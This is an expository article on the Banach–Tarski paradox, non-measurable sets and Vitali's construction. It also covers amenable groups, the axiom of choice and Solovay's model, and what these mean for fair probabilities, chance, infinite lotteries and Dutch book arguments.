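# The Banach–Tarski Paradox and Non-Measurable Sets in Probability and Decision

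## How can one ball be cut up and put together as two?

The Banach–Tarski paradox is a theorem that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and, by turning and sliding the pieces without stretching or bending them, reassembled into two balls, each as large as the first. The Polish mathematicians Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski published it in 1924. People call it a paradox because it conflicts with the intuition that moving things cannot change how much of them there is, but it contains no contradiction, and the proof is valid. The pieces are sets of points so intricate that they have no volume, which is different from having a volume of zero. Mathematicians call such sets non-measurable. They also matter in probability theory. The chance that a random point on a sphere lands in some region is ordinarily the region's share of the total area, so this rule gives no probability for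 a region without an area.

In 1914 the German mathematician Felix Hausdorff removed a set of points that can be listed one by one from the surface of a sphere, and split the rest into three sets, X, Y and Z. One rotation carries X onto Y, another carries Y onto Z and, according to *Solutions to congruences using sets with the property of Baire*, a third carries Z onto X and Y together. So Z ought to be both one third and two thirds of the surface. This is Hausdorff's paradox, and Banach and Tarski built on it. Wahlberg (2022), in *The Banach-Tarski Paradox*, argues that Hausdorff had in effect already doubled the ball and deserves the credit.

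Two sets are equidecomposable if they can be split into the same finite number of non-overlapping pieces, paired so that a rotation, a translation or both carries each piece of the first set onto its partner in the second. The Banach–Tarski theorem is that a ball is equidecomposable with two non-overlapping balls of the same radius. The 1924 paper also contains the stronger result that any two balls of different radii are equidecomposable. In *On Decomposition of Point Sets into Respectively Congruent Parts (1924)*, the first English translation, McFarland, McFarland and Smith (2014) give this as the paper's best-known result. Neither result includes the number of pieces. Robinson (1947), in *On the decomposition of spheres*, found that five is the smallest number that doubles a ball.

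### Lists, choices and sizes

A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, first, second, third and so on, that eventually reaches every member. The whole numbers are countable, and so are the fractions. The points of a line segment or a sphere are not countable, because every list of them leaves some out. Combining countably many countable sets gives another countable set.

The axiom of choice is the principle that, given any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even when no rule for picking can be stated. For a finite collection, the other standard axioms of set theory are enough to prove this. Schwartz (2023), in *The Banach Tarski Theorem*, states the version that matters here and remarks that it "seems innocent enough": given a collection of non-overlapping sets of points in space, there is a new set with exactly one point from each.

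A measure is a function that assigns sizes (length, area, volume or probability) to sets. Lebesgue measure is the standard one for ordinary space. It agrees with the school formulas for boxes and balls, and rotations and translations leave it unchanged. It is finitely additive, meaning that the size of a union of finitely many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. It is also countably additive, meaning that the same holds for an infinite list of non-overlapping sets. For example, pieces measuring a half, a quarter, an eighth of a metre and so on add up to one metre. Countable additivity implies that a countable set of points on a sphere has area zero, because each point has area zero.

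Lebesgue measure assigns no size to some sets, which are called non-measurable. As a rough first description, Goodsell and Nebel's *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* says that the measurable sets on a sphere are those that rectangular patches can approximate through repeated use of complements, countable unions and countable intersections. Any region a person could draw is measurable.

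### Two rotations that never cancel out

The proof begins with two rotations of a ball centred at the origin. Let a be the rotation by arccos(1/3), about 70.5 degrees, around the z-axis, and let b be the rotation by the same angle around the x-axis. Their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, are the same rotations backwards. A word is a string of these four letters, carried out from right to left, so ab⁻¹ means "first b⁻¹, then a". A word is reduced if no letter is next to its inverse, since such a pair cancels out. The empty word is the identity, the rotation that leaves every point where it is.

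When the angle is arccos(1/3), no reduced word except the empty one returns the ball to its starting position, whereas aaaa would do so if the angle were 90 degrees. *The Banach-Tarski Paradox* (Buchhorn, 2022) proves the same result for arccos(3/5) by tracking which numbers are divisible by 5, and the method also works here with 3.

Take a word whose rightmost letter is a or a⁻¹, and follow the point (1, 0, 0) as the letters act on it one by one. After the first letter it sits at (1, ±2√2, 0)/3. The claim is that after n letters it sits at (p, q√2, r)/3ⁿ, where p, q and r are whole numbers and q is not a multiple of 3. One more letter changes the three numbers as follows, with the upper sign for the letter and the lower sign for its inverse:

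- a or a⁻¹ turns p into p ∓ 4q, q into q ± 2p, and r into 3r;
- b or b⁻¹ turns p into 3p, q into q ∓ 2r, and r into r ± 4q.

Suppose an a-letter acts just after a b-letter. The b-letter has tripled p, so the new q differs from the old one by a multiple of 3 and is still not divisible by 3. The same holds when a b-letter acts just after an a-letter, because the a-letter has tripled r. If a letter repeats, a line of algebra shows that the new q is 2q − 9q₀, where q₀ is the value one letter before q, and 3 does not divide this either. So the second coordinate is never zero again, and the point never returns to (1, 0, 0).

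If a word w whose rightmost letter is b or b⁻¹ were the identity, then a⁻¹wa would be the identity too. But after any cancelling at its left end, a⁻¹wa is a non-empty reduced word that ends in a, and no such word is the identity, as shown in the last paragraph.

It follows that two different reduced words always give two different rotations. Mathematicians call a collection of this kind a free group on two generators. (A flat disc has nothing like it: turns about the centre of a disc can be made in either order with the same result, so aba⁻¹b⁻¹ would be the identity.)

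### Four pieces, two copies

The doubling happens in the set of reduced words. Let W(x) be the set of reduced words that begin with the letter x. Every reduced word except the identity lies in exactly one of W(a), W(a⁻¹), W(b) and W(b⁻¹). Putting a in front of a word in W(a⁻¹) cancels the leading a⁻¹. What remains is either the identity or a word that begins with a letter other than a, because a never comes right after a⁻¹ in a reduced word. The single rotation a therefore turns W(a⁻¹) into W(a⁻¹), W(b), W(b⁻¹) and the identity combined.

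The identity is a nuisance, as it belongs to none of the four. If it goes in with W(a), then the rotated set must not contain it too, so a⁻¹ has to leave W(a⁻¹) and join it. But then the rotated set must not contain a⁻¹, so a⁻² has to leave, and so on down the line. Moving all the powers at once settles the matter:

- A is W(a) together with the identity and a⁻¹, a⁻², a⁻³ and so on;
- B is the rest of W(a⁻¹);
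- C is W(b⁻¹);
- D is W(b).

These four sets share no word and leave none out. They satisfy two equations, where aB means the set of words that result from putting a in front of each word in B:

aB = B ∪ C ∪ D and bC = A ∪ B ∪ C.

Some short words show the equations at work.

| Word | Its piece | Letter put in front | Result | Piece of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a⁻¹b | B | a | b | D |
| a⁻¹b⁻¹ | B | a | b⁻¹ | C |
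| a⁻¹a⁻¹b | B | a | a⁻¹b | B |
| b⁻¹ | C | b | identity | A |
| b⁻¹a⁻¹ | C | b | a⁻¹ | A |
| b⁻¹a⁻¹b | C | b | a⁻¹b | B |
| b⁻¹b⁻¹ | C | b | b⁻¹ | C |

So A and aB together make up the whole group, and so do D and bC, which means the four pieces yield two full copies. This is not very surprising yet, since infinite sets often match parts of themselves (there are as many even numbers as whole numbers). It becomes surprising when the same arithmetic applies to a solid object that has a size.

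### From words to the surface of a sphere

The orbit of a point on the sphere's surface is the set of all places the group's rotations can move it to. Given a starting point m in an orbit, every other point in that orbit is wm for some word w, so sorting the words into A, B, C and D also sorts the points.

This works only if exactly one word leads from the starting point to each point, and some points can be reached by more than one. Every rotation except the identity fixes two points, the ends of its axis, which we call poles. There are countably many words (4 of length one, 12 of length two, 36 of length three, and so on), so there are countably many poles. Together they have area zero, and we can set them aside for now. If m is not a pole and two words u and v carry it to the same place, then v⁻¹u fixes m, so v⁻¹u is the identity and u and v are the same word.

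Each orbit is countable and the sphere is not, so there are uncountably many orbits, and none has a natural starting point. The axiom of choice supplies a set M that contains exactly one starting point from each. From here on, let A stand for the set of all points wm with w in the original A and m in M, and likewise for B, C and D. The two equations still hold for these sets of points. For example, rotating B by a gives a set that covers B, C and D. The four sets can therefore be rearranged into two copies of the sphere, each missing only the poles.

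Nobody has an explicit rule for constructing M. Some part of the axiom of choice is necessary, though Straffelini and Zambanini (2026) point out in *Minimal Banach–Tarski decompositions* that a principle weaker than the full axiom is enough. They also write that Banach and Tarski set out to support their own aversion to the axiom. Banach and Tarski's 1924 paper is more neutral. It remarks that the axiom's role in the reasoning deserves attention, and notes that a believable theorem about polygons, proved in the same paper, relies on the axiom even more heavily.

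The poles still have to be put back. An example of Wahlberg's shows how a rotation can remove a point from a set or restore it. If a point on a circle is rotated by one radian over and over, it never returns to an earlier position, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Its positions therefore form an infinite sequence of different points. Rotating the whole sequence by one radian moves each point to the position of the next and leaves the first position empty. The reverse rotation fills that position again.

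The same method absorbs all the poles at once. Choose an axis that passes through no pole. For some angles of rotation around this axis, one pole lands on another after some number of turns. There are only countably many pairs of poles and countably many numbers of turns, so only countably many angles do this, and we can let ρ be a rotation by an angle that doesn't. Let E be the set of all poles and their images under ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. Then ρ carries E onto E without the poles. The sphere is therefore equidecomposable with the sphere minus its poles, using two pieces: E, which is rotated by ρ, and the rest of the sphere, which stays fixed. Reversing this process on each of the two copies makes both complete spheres.

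This detour requires extra pieces. Straffelini and Zambanini show how to avoid it by sorting the poles themselves into A, B, C and D. Two rotations that fix the same pole share an axis, so the order in which they act makes no difference. In a free group, that happens only when both are powers of a single word. In each orbit of poles, take the shortest word ω, other than the identity, that fixes some point x there. Each point of the orbit can then be reached from x by exactly one word that ends neither in ω nor in the inverse of ω's first letter, and that word determines the point's piece. The equations still hold if the identity and ω lie in the same piece, and a slight change to the partition can always put them there.

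The result is Robinson's 1947 partition, which splits the entire surface of a sphere into four sets A, B, C and D. One rotation carries B onto B ∪ C ∪ D, and another carries C onto A ∪ B ∪ C. At least four pieces are needed. With three, one of the two copies would consist of a single piece. A piece that covers the whole sphere after a rotation must have been the whole sphere before it, so nothing would be left for the other copy.

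Robinson's more general theorem also explains why Hausdorff had to leave out some points. A sphere can be split to fit any system of such equations unless the system requires a set to be a rotation of its own complement. Hausdorff's system does require this when no points are missing, because X and Y together then make up the complement of Z. No rotation can carry Z onto its complement, because the rotation would leave the two ends of its axis in place, and each end would have to be both in Z and outside it.

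### From the surface to the solid ball

To extend this doubling from the surface to the solid ball, we replace each point of the surface with the line segment running inward from it, up to but not including the centre. Each piece of the surface becomes a bundle of segments, and the same rotations rearrange these bundles into two balls without centres. The original centre completes one ball, so the other still lacks its centre.

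The circle trick also fills the hole at the ball's centre. We take a circle inside the ball that passes through the centre, and turn it repeatedly by one radian about its own axis. The centre's successive positions form an endless sequence, and turning that sequence back by one step fills the hole. The axis has to miss the centre, because otherwise the rotation would leave the centre where it is. *Amenability of groups and G-sets* (2017) puts the axis half a radius away. (Buchhorn mistakenly counts this move among the rotations about the centre.) This completes the proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, in *The Banach–Tarski Paradox in Isabelle/HOL*, use the same approach in a form that a computer can check line by line.

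Early proofs used more pieces than necessary. John von Neumann claimed nine in 1929, and in 1945 Wacław Sierpiński used eight, three for one ball and five for the other. Robinson reduced the number to five by changing how one orbit is divided. He chose an orbit on the outer surface that contains no poles and, in that orbit alone, left the identity out of A, so that the four sets there are W(a), W(a⁻¹), W(b⁻¹) and W(b). These still give two full copies of the orbit, with its starting point left over. The centre of the ball goes into A, which never moves, so the first copy keeps its centre. The leftover point, which is the fifth piece by itself, moves inward to become the centre of the second copy.

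Four pieces are too few. Each new ball would have to consist of two pieces, and only one of the four contains the old centre. The new ball without that piece must get its centre from another point, so one of its two pieces must undergo a motion that shifts the centre. However small the shift, that piece misses at least a closed hemisphere (half the surface, edge included) of the new ball. Its partner must supply this hemisphere, and can only have got it from the surface of the original ball. The two pieces for the other new ball then have less than a closed hemisphere of surface between them. If either of them shifted, the other would have to supply a closed hemisphere, which it does not have. Both therefore only rotate about the centre, but two patches that each fit inside an open hemisphere cannot cover a sphere.

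Straffelini and Zambanini have extended the count to any number of copies. Making n spheres out of one takes 2n pieces, and making n balls out of one takes 3n − 1.

Repeated doubling also gives the stronger form of the theorem, which popular accounts describe as taking a pea apart and reassembling it as the Sun. A pea yields any number of peas, and enough peas would cover the Sun, so the Sun is equidecomposable with some part of the pea. The pea is also equidecomposable with part of the Sun, since it fits inside. Banach proved that when each of two sets is equidecomposable with part of the other, the whole sets are equidecomposable.

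### Why no volume appears, and why no one can do it

Volume does not rule out turning one ball into two, because the pieces have no defined volume. Rotations and translations preserve the volume of any set that has one, so if every piece had a volume, the total would be the same before and after the pieces were moved.

The pieces cannot all have areas, which is easiest to see on the surface of the ball. Suppose A, B, C and D all had areas. A rotation carries B onto B ∪ C ∪ D, so the area of B would equal the areas of B, C and D combined, and C and D would have area zero. Another rotation carries C onto A ∪ B ∪ C, so A and B would also have area zero. By finite additivity, the whole sphere would then have area zero, which is false.

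That shows only that at least one piece is non-measurable, but in fact all four are. The inner measure of a set is the size of the largest measurable set inside it, and the outer measure is the size of the smallest measurable set that contains it. If the whole sphere has size 1, then each of the four pieces has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, as Goodsell and Nebel note, which is the widest gap possible. No piece contains a measurable region of positive area, yet every patch of the surface, however small, contains points from all four pieces.

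A physical ball cannot be cut this way. Buchhorn observes that the pieces would have to be far more intricate than the atomic structure of matter. The proof also needs a ball with infinitely many points, in which rotating a set can produce the same set with one point missing. A lead ball has finitely many atoms, and dividing and rearranging them does not change their number. Moving the pieces is not the obstacle, since Trevor Wilson proved in 2005 that suitable pieces can slide into place without colliding.

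## Why can't every set of outcomes have a probability?

Suppose a pointer fixed at the centre of a circle is spun until it stops at some point on the circle. The spinner is fair if rotating a set of points never changes its probability, a requirement called rotational symmetry. Every quarter of the circle then has probability 1/4. But some sets can't be given any probability, even zero, under this requirement. The proof goes back to a 1905 construction by the mathematician Giuseppe Vitali and is much shorter than the one for the ball.

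Two points of the circle are in the same class if the gap between them is a rational fraction of a turn, such as 1/2 or 3/7. As with the orbits on the sphere, each class is countable and there are uncountably many classes. By the axiom of choice, there is a set V that contains exactly one point from each class. For every rational number q from 0 up to but not including 1, V(q) is the set V rotated by q of a turn.

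These copies of V fill the circle, because any point x shares a class with some member v of V, so x is v rotated by a fraction of a turn. The copies never overlap. If v rotated by q were the same point as w rotated by r, then v and w would differ by a fraction of a turn and belong to the same class. Since V has only one point from each class, v and w would be the same point, so q and r would be the same fraction.

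Suppose V has probability p. Every copy also has probability p by rotational symmetry. There are countably many copies, so the probability of the whole circle is p + p + p + … by countable additivity. This sum is 0 if p is 0 and infinite if p is positive, but the whole circle should have probability 1, so V has no probability.

Countable additivity enters only at that last step. Finite additivity would tell us that any n copies have a combined probability of np, which cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/n for every n and must be 0. And there the argument would stop, because finite additivity allows a circle of probability 1 to consist of infinitely many sets of probability 0. (Whether a probability should be allowed to behave like this is the main dispute about lotteries with infinitely many tickets.)

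Tomkowicz and Wagon (2016) point out in *The Banach–Tarski Paradox* that the same copies can also be rearranged into two circles. Suppose the copies are numbered. The first stays in place, the third is rotated to the second's position, the fifth to the third's, and so on, until the odd-numbered copies cover the whole circle. The even-numbered copies can be rotated in the same way to cover a second circle. This is a Banach–Tarski paradox with infinitely many pieces.

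### Two dimensions and three

Banach proved in 1923 that the conflict disappears on the line and in the plane if we require only finite additivity. Each has a finitely additive measure that assigns a value to every set, agrees with Lebesgue measure wherever Lebesgue measure exists, and does not change under rotations, translations or reflections. The circle has one too, so a fair spinner can give every set a finitely additive probability, and Vitali's set then gets 0. Nobody can write down a formula for such a measure, because the proof that one exists relies on a form of the axiom of choice. But its existence shows that a disc cannot be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two discs of the same size.

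In three dimensions this way out is closed. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a point about to be picked at random from a cube with sides of length 1. The pick is fair if moving a set around inside the cube, without stretching it, never changes its probability. Suppose every set of points in the cube has a probability P, and let B be a ball small enough for two separate copies of it to fit inside, say with radius 1/5. By the Banach–Tarski theorem, B splits into finitely many pieces that make up two such copies. Then:

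- P(B) is the sum of the probabilities of the pieces, by finite additivity;
- that sum stays the same when the pieces move, by symmetry;
- after the move it is the sum of the probabilities of two balls, each of which has probability P(B).

So P(B) = 2P(B), which means P(B) = 0. A little cube with sides of length 1/5 fits inside B, so it must have probability 0 too. But 125 copies of it fill the large cube, so the large cube has probability 0, when it should have probability 1.

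The argument adds only finitely many probabilities at a time, so someone who doubts countable additivity can't dismiss this result the way they can Vitali's set. Thong prefers the cube to the spinner for this reason.

### Von Neumann's diagnosis

Von Neumann (1929), in *Zur allgemeinen Theorie des Masses*, traced the difference between two dimensions and three to the motions. According to Halmos, in *Von Neumann on Measure and Ergodic Theory*, some mathematicians concluded instead that space itself changes character between two dimensions and three, in a "slightly mysterious manner".

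Mathematicians now call a group of motions amenable if it has a finitely additive measure of total size 1 that covers every set of motions in the group and stays the same when one further motion follows every member of a set. Such a measure also gives a probability to every set E in any space the group moves. For a fixed point x in that space, the probability of E is the size of the set of motions that take x into E.

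The whole numbers, with addition, are the simplest infinite case. They correspond to repeated turns of a circle by one radian, forwards or backwards. We can measure a set of whole numbers by its share of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Shifting the set by one place changes this share by at most 2/n, which tends to zero as n grows. For some sets the share does not converge, but a consequence of the axiom of choice lets us assign limiting values to all sets at once, so that the values of finitely many disjoint sets add up to the value of their union.

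This kind of averaging fails in the free group from the proof of the Banach–Tarski theorem. About two thirds of the reduced words with at most n letters have exactly n letters, so putting the same letter in front of every word takes about half of them out of this set, however large n is. No other averaging method can work either. The pieces A, B, C and D make up the group once as they stand and twice after B and C are moved, so if the group were amenable, their total size would be both 1 and 2.

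A group is amenable if the order of its motions makes no difference, or if it is built up from such groups in finitely many stages. The motions of the plane form a group of the second kind, because translations can be made in any order and, if we ignore translations, only rotations and reflections remain. By contrast, the rotations of a sphere and the motions of three-dimensional space both contain a free group.

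Halmos describes testing this diagnosis by keeping the space and changing the group. If we allow transformations of the plane that stretch shapes but preserve their areas, the group contains a free group, and no suitable finitely additive measure on all sets exists. If we allow only translations in three-dimensional space, the order of motions no longer matters, and a suitable measure exists. So in three dimensions, it is rotations about different axes that rule out such a measure.

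### Which assumption should go?

For a random point on a sphere, four assumptions cannot all be true: the axiom of choice holds, probability is finitely additive, rotating a set does not change its probability, and every set of outcomes has a probability. The same conflict arises on the circle if we replace finite additivity with countable additivity.

Hardly anyone gives up finite additivity. Outer measure is an example of what remains without it. It is defined for every set and rotations don't change it, but each of the four pieces of the sphere has outer measure 1, so their outer measures add up to 4, although the whole sphere has outer measure 1. Outer measures are therefore not probabilities, though they may be useful as bounds on a probability.

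Standard practice gives up totality, the requirement that every set of outcomes have a probability. A textbook probability covers only a chosen collection of sets, which contains the set of all outcomes, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members. On the sphere, these are normally the measurable sets. The restriction makes almost no difference in everyday work, such as insurance, where the probability of a Vitali set isn't needed. It still matters in principle, because "the pointer will stop in V" is a proposition that is true or false once the spinner stops, yet the theory assigns it no probability.

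### Living without the axiom of choice

Some people think the problem lies with the axiom of choice. The physicist Roger Penrose is cautious about the axiom and counts the Banach–Tarski theorem among its "alarming consequences". In 1970 the American logician Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory, a structure in which the other axioms hold but the full axiom of choice fails, and in which every set of real numbers is measurable. Vitali's set does not exist in this model, and a fair, countably additive probability can cover every set of points on a circle. A weaker principle, dependent choice, still holds. It allows an endless sequence of choices made one after another and is enough for most of analysis.

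The construction requires that inaccessible cardinals be consistent with the other axioms (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025, *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice*). Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of forming bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them, and standard set theory cannot prove that any exist. Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that this consistency assumption is unavoidable.

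Rejecting the axiom of choice would also cause problems in algebra. The axiom is equivalent to the statement that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which all the others can be built in exactly one way. Blass and Kulshreshtha note that without the axiom, a vector space may have no basis, or it may have two bases of different sizes, in which case its dimension is no longer well defined.

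Dropping the full axiom of choice but keeping its more useful consequences does not eliminate non-measurable sets either. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool of analysis that extends linear functions from part of a space to the whole of it, is strictly weaker than choice. But Foreman and Wehrung (1991), in *The Hahn-Banach theorem implies the existence of a non-Lebesgue measurable set*, proved that it still produces a non-measurable set, and Pawlikowski (1991), in *The Hahn-Banach theorem implies the Banach-Tarski paradox*, derived the doubling of the ball from it.

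*Life without "choice"* (Sofi, 2026) explains how the first of these proofs works. The Hahn–Banach theorem is equivalent to the statement that any system of events closed under "and", "or" and "not" has a finitely additive probability. The proof uses this to put a probability on each orbit, instead of picking a starting point in each orbit as the proof of the Banach–Tarski theorem does.

Suppose every set of points on the sphere had a rotationally symmetric probability. The poles would have probability 0, because some rotation carries them to infinitely many non-overlapping positions, so we can leave them out. Take any set S of words in the free group. For each remaining point x, the words in S carry x to a set of points in its orbit, and the probability on that orbit assigns a number to that set. Define the size of S as the average of this number over all x. These sizes would make the free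 group amenable, which it is not. A principle that guarantees finitely additive probabilities on the orbits is therefore enough to rule out a rotationally symmetric probability defined for every set on the sphere.

*It Is Best to Accept the Banach Tarski Paradox* (Wagon, 2017) gives another reason to keep the axiom of choice. If every set of real numbers is measurable, the real numbers can be divided into strictly more classes than there are real numbers, even though no class is empty and no number is in two classes. These classes are the real-line version of Vitali's, with two numbers in the same class if they differ by a rational number. It is as if an American football league with 1,696 players could be reorganized into more than 1,696 teams under the same conditions.

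The comparison rests on two older theorems. Jan Mycielski proved in 1964, without the axiom of choice, that we can pair each real number with a class of its own, so there are at least as many classes as numbers. Sierpiński proved in 1916 that we cannot pair each class with a real number of its own if all sets of reals are measurable. To see why in Solovay's model, suppose each class had its own real number as a label, and every real number took the label of its class. Adding a fraction to a number does not change its label, so the set of numbers with labels below any given value does not change when we shift it by a fraction. A measurable set with this property either has measure zero or contains everything except a set of measure zero. It follows that almost all real numbers have the same label and so belong to a single class, which is impossible because each class is countable and therefore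 has measure zero.

Taylor and Wagon call this division paradox just as unsettling as the one it replaces, and Wagon concludes that mathematics should keep the axiom of choice. A defender of Solovay's model could disagree, because that conclusion depends on which oddity one finds easier to accept. "More classes than numbers" means here that no function labels each class with a different real number, and someone who doubts that we can always choose a member from each class may not find that so strange. Still, the division paradox shows that dropping the axiom would not save all our ordinary intuitions about size.

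### Living without symmetry

Every set can have a probability if we don't require the probabilities to be fair. Thong gives the extreme example of fixing one point of the cube and assigning a set probability 1 if it contains that point and 0 if it does not. This rule assigns a probability to every set and is countably additive, but it describes a pick that always gives the fixed point.

Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that objective chances are total and asymmetric. Objective chance here is a physical feature of a spinner, like its mass. Without assuming anything about fairness, Hoek makes four claims about where the pointer stops: it is certain to stop at exactly one angle, no single angle has a positive chance, every set of angles has a chance, and chances are countably additive.

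Hoek's four claims imply that the continuum hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is Georg Cantor's conjecture that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the set of all real numbers, or equivalently that the set of all real numbers has the smallest uncountable size. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. Its falsity follows from Hoek's claims because Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that no set of the smallest uncountable size can have chances of this kind.

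To see why, arrange the outcomes in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors, which is possible for a set of that size. For every outcome α, number its predecessors with different whole numbers, and let S(β, n) be the set of all α in whose numbering β has the number n. For a fixed β, the sets S(β, 1), S(β, 2) and so on contain every outcome except β and its predecessors. Those exceptions are countable and have total chance 0, so at least one of the sets has a positive chance. There are uncountably many β but only countably many numbers, so for some n, S(β, n) has a positive chance for uncountably many β. For that n, the sets S(β, n) do not overlap, since no α has two predecessors with the same number. But at most one of several non-overlapping events can have a chance above 1/2, at most two can have a chance above 1/3, and so on, so only countably many can have positive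 chances.

Totality, the claim that every event has a chance, is the claim most in need of defence. Hoek defends it with the example of a lamp that sometimes blinks when a button press sets off a hidden random mechanism. After 81 blinks in 100 presses, anyone would put the chance of a blink at about 80 per cent. But suppose blinking might have no chance at all, not even zero. Hoek argues that we couldn't tell whether the 81 blinks count for or against this, so even a slight possibility of chanceless events would undermine the inference. Statistical reasoning assumes totality, and its success in science is evidence that totality is true.

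The main objection is that scientists only deal with events they can observe. A non-measurable set of angles is so finely scattered that no device could detect whether the pointer had landed in it. The success of statistics would then be evidence that observable events have chances, but not that other events do. Hoek replies that this is like granting that all the emeralds we can see are green while keeping an open mind about the distant ones.

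The comparison is weaker than it looks because distant emeralds differ from nearby ones only in location, while mathematicians' expectations about size can fail badly for complicated sets, as the set theorist Joel David Hamkins has stressed. Hoek concedes that this difference weakens the argument, but maintains that inductions over mixed collections can still be good. For example, mathematicians believe that the digits of π are evenly distributed, based on the digits computed so far.

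Then there is the price in symmetry. In lecture notes for a course at MIT, giving up uniformity "means changing the subject", since the aim there is to extend the ordinary notion of length. Hoek is after chance, and can answer that no real spinner is perfectly fair anyway. Vitali's theorem, on this view, shows only that a perfectly fair one is impossible. (For an endless row of coin tosses the price is higher, as the tosses could not be both perfectly fair and perfectly independent, and Hoek is less confident of totality there.)

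But the unfairness would have to be large. The countably many copies of Vitali's set would need chances that add up to 1, so some finite number of them would have a combined chance above 99 per cent. Rotating these copies by a small enough rational fraction of a full turn moves them all onto different copies, whose combined chance is below 1 per cent. This would hold for every spinner, however well made, and for turns too small to see. Hoek could reply that nobody will ever observe either event, but the objector doubts that such events have chances for the same reason.

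## Can a lottery with infinitely many tickets be fair?

Vitali's set has no probability because a countable infinity of equal shares cannot add up to 1. The same problem arises for a fair lottery with one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, where exactly one ticket wins and every ticket is equally likely to win. If each ticket had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would have a combined probability of 2, and any other positive probability fails in the same way. If each ticket had probability 0, then by countable additivity the probability that some ticket wins would also be 0, even though one ticket must win.

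The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti blamed countable additivity. De Finetti took probabilities to be credences, a person's degrees of confidence in propositions, and saw nothing irrational in having the same credence in every ticket. Countable additivity forbids this. Everyone would have to put at least 99 per cent of their credence in some finite batch of tickets and leave the rest for the infinitely many others. De Finetti found it strange, as Howson (2024) recounts in *Beyond finite additivity*, that a purely formal axiom should dictate such a lopsided opinion. (The lottery is a later addition. Norton, in *The Infinite Lottery*, points out that de Finetti wrote only of an integer "chosen at random".)

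Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that any actual way of picking a number would favour small ones. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, replies that credences need not match the bias of the mechanism. Suppose you pick one of two identical-looking coins at random, and one lands heads 90 per cent of the time while the other lands tails 90 per cent of the time. You know your coin is biased, but your credence in heads should still be 1/2. Bartha admits that this only moves the dispute to how likely each possible mechanism is.

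### A lottery machine made from a spinner

Norton's *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine* starts with the simplest design, a fair spinner. The rational fractions of a turn are countable, so we can give each ticket its own fraction, and a ticket wins if the pointer stops exactly there. This favours no ticket. But each fraction has probability 0, and there are only countably many, so the probability of getting any winner is also 0.

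The rotated copies of Vitali's set fix that. Like the tickets, the copies are countably infinite in number, so each ticket can have its own copy and win if the pointer stops in it. Every point of the circle lies in exactly one copy, so every spin has a winner. The draw is fair because a rotation carries any copy onto any other. The copies have no defined probability, so the problem of adding up equal probabilities doesn't arise.

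But nobody could read the result. Even if we knew that the pointer had stopped at exactly 1/e of a turn, we couldn't say which copy contains that point. A vast number of sets would work, and the axiom of choice doesn't specify one.

Norton argues that every machine built from ordinary random devices fails in one of these two ways. If the winning sets have probabilities, these are equal and therefore 0, so the machine works with probability 0. Otherwise the sets are non-measurable, and nobody knows how to construct such sets. Another design, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, uses infinitely many spinners, and the one that gives the smallest number wins. With probability 1 there is no smallest number, because the results come as close to zero as you like. There would be a winner with probability 1 if we replaced the usual order of the numbers with a well-ordering, in which every set has a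 first member, but the well-ordering comes from the axiom of choice and nobody can write it down.

Dropping countable additivity allows each copy of Vitali's set to have probability 0, but saying which points belong to each copy is no easier.

Norton's argument assumes that nobody will ever define a non-measurable set explicitly. Solovay's model supports this assumption but doesn't quite prove it. The argument also leaves out devices that don't follow ordinary probability theory. A quantum particle with an exactly known momentum is spread evenly along an infinite line, so if we divide the line into equal intervals, the particle is equally likely to be found in each. Norton accepts this as a fair infinite lottery, but its chances are not probabilities, because no scaling makes them add up to 1.

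### What finite additivity allows

De Finetti's solution was to require only finite additivity. Each ticket, and so every finite set of tickets, has probability 0, while the whole lottery has probability 1. Infinite sets of tickets can have sensible probabilities in between. For example, the share of even numbers among the numbers from 1 to n tends to 1/2 as n grows, so we can give the even-numbered tickets probability 1/2.

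For some sets, the share of the numbers up to n that belong to the set never approaches a limit as n grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up about 10 per cent of the numbers up to 100, about 90 per cent up to 1,000, about 10 per cent up to 10,000, and so on. The limiting values from the discussion of amenable groups are defined for these sets too.

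Even this lottery isn't fair in every sense. In a finite fair lottery, we can shuffle the numbers on the tickets in any way without changing any probabilities. Norton shows that requiring the same here leads to a contradiction. We can sort the tickets into three classes by the remainder when their number is divided by 3. We can swap the labels of any two classes, so all three have the same probability p. But we can also pair the tickets in one class with those in the other two combined, since both sets are countably infinite, and swap those labels. Then p = 2p, so p is 0, but the three classes make up the whole lottery, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

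Norton concludes that the chances in such a lottery are not even finitely additive. Bartha instead gives up the free relabelling, and allows only shifts and rearrangements of finitely many tickets. This seems a smaller sacrifice, because we don't expect the probabilities of a random point on a line segment to stay the same when we stretch one half and squeeze the other. Pairing a third of the tickets with the remaining two thirds is a similar distortion.

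### Fifty cents for a dollar

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the bettor's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a bettor has credence 0 in each ticket, and a bookmaker offers to buy tickets that each pay $1 if they win. The bettor thinks any positive price is a good one, so he sells ticket 1 for $0.25, ticket 2 for $0.125, and ticket n for 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars. The sales bring in $0.50 in total. One ticket must win, so the bettor pays out $1 and loses $0.50, whichever ticket it is.

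De Finetti's supporters used to have a good reply. Each point on a fair spinner also has probability 0, so the argument seemed to rule out fair spinners too, which nobody wants to do. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* develops an answer from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The bettor above sells only at strictly favourable prices. To lose for certain on the spinner, a bettor would have to sell a ticket for every point, and uncountably many positive prices always add up to infinity. The argument therefore rules out the fair lottery but not the fair spinner.

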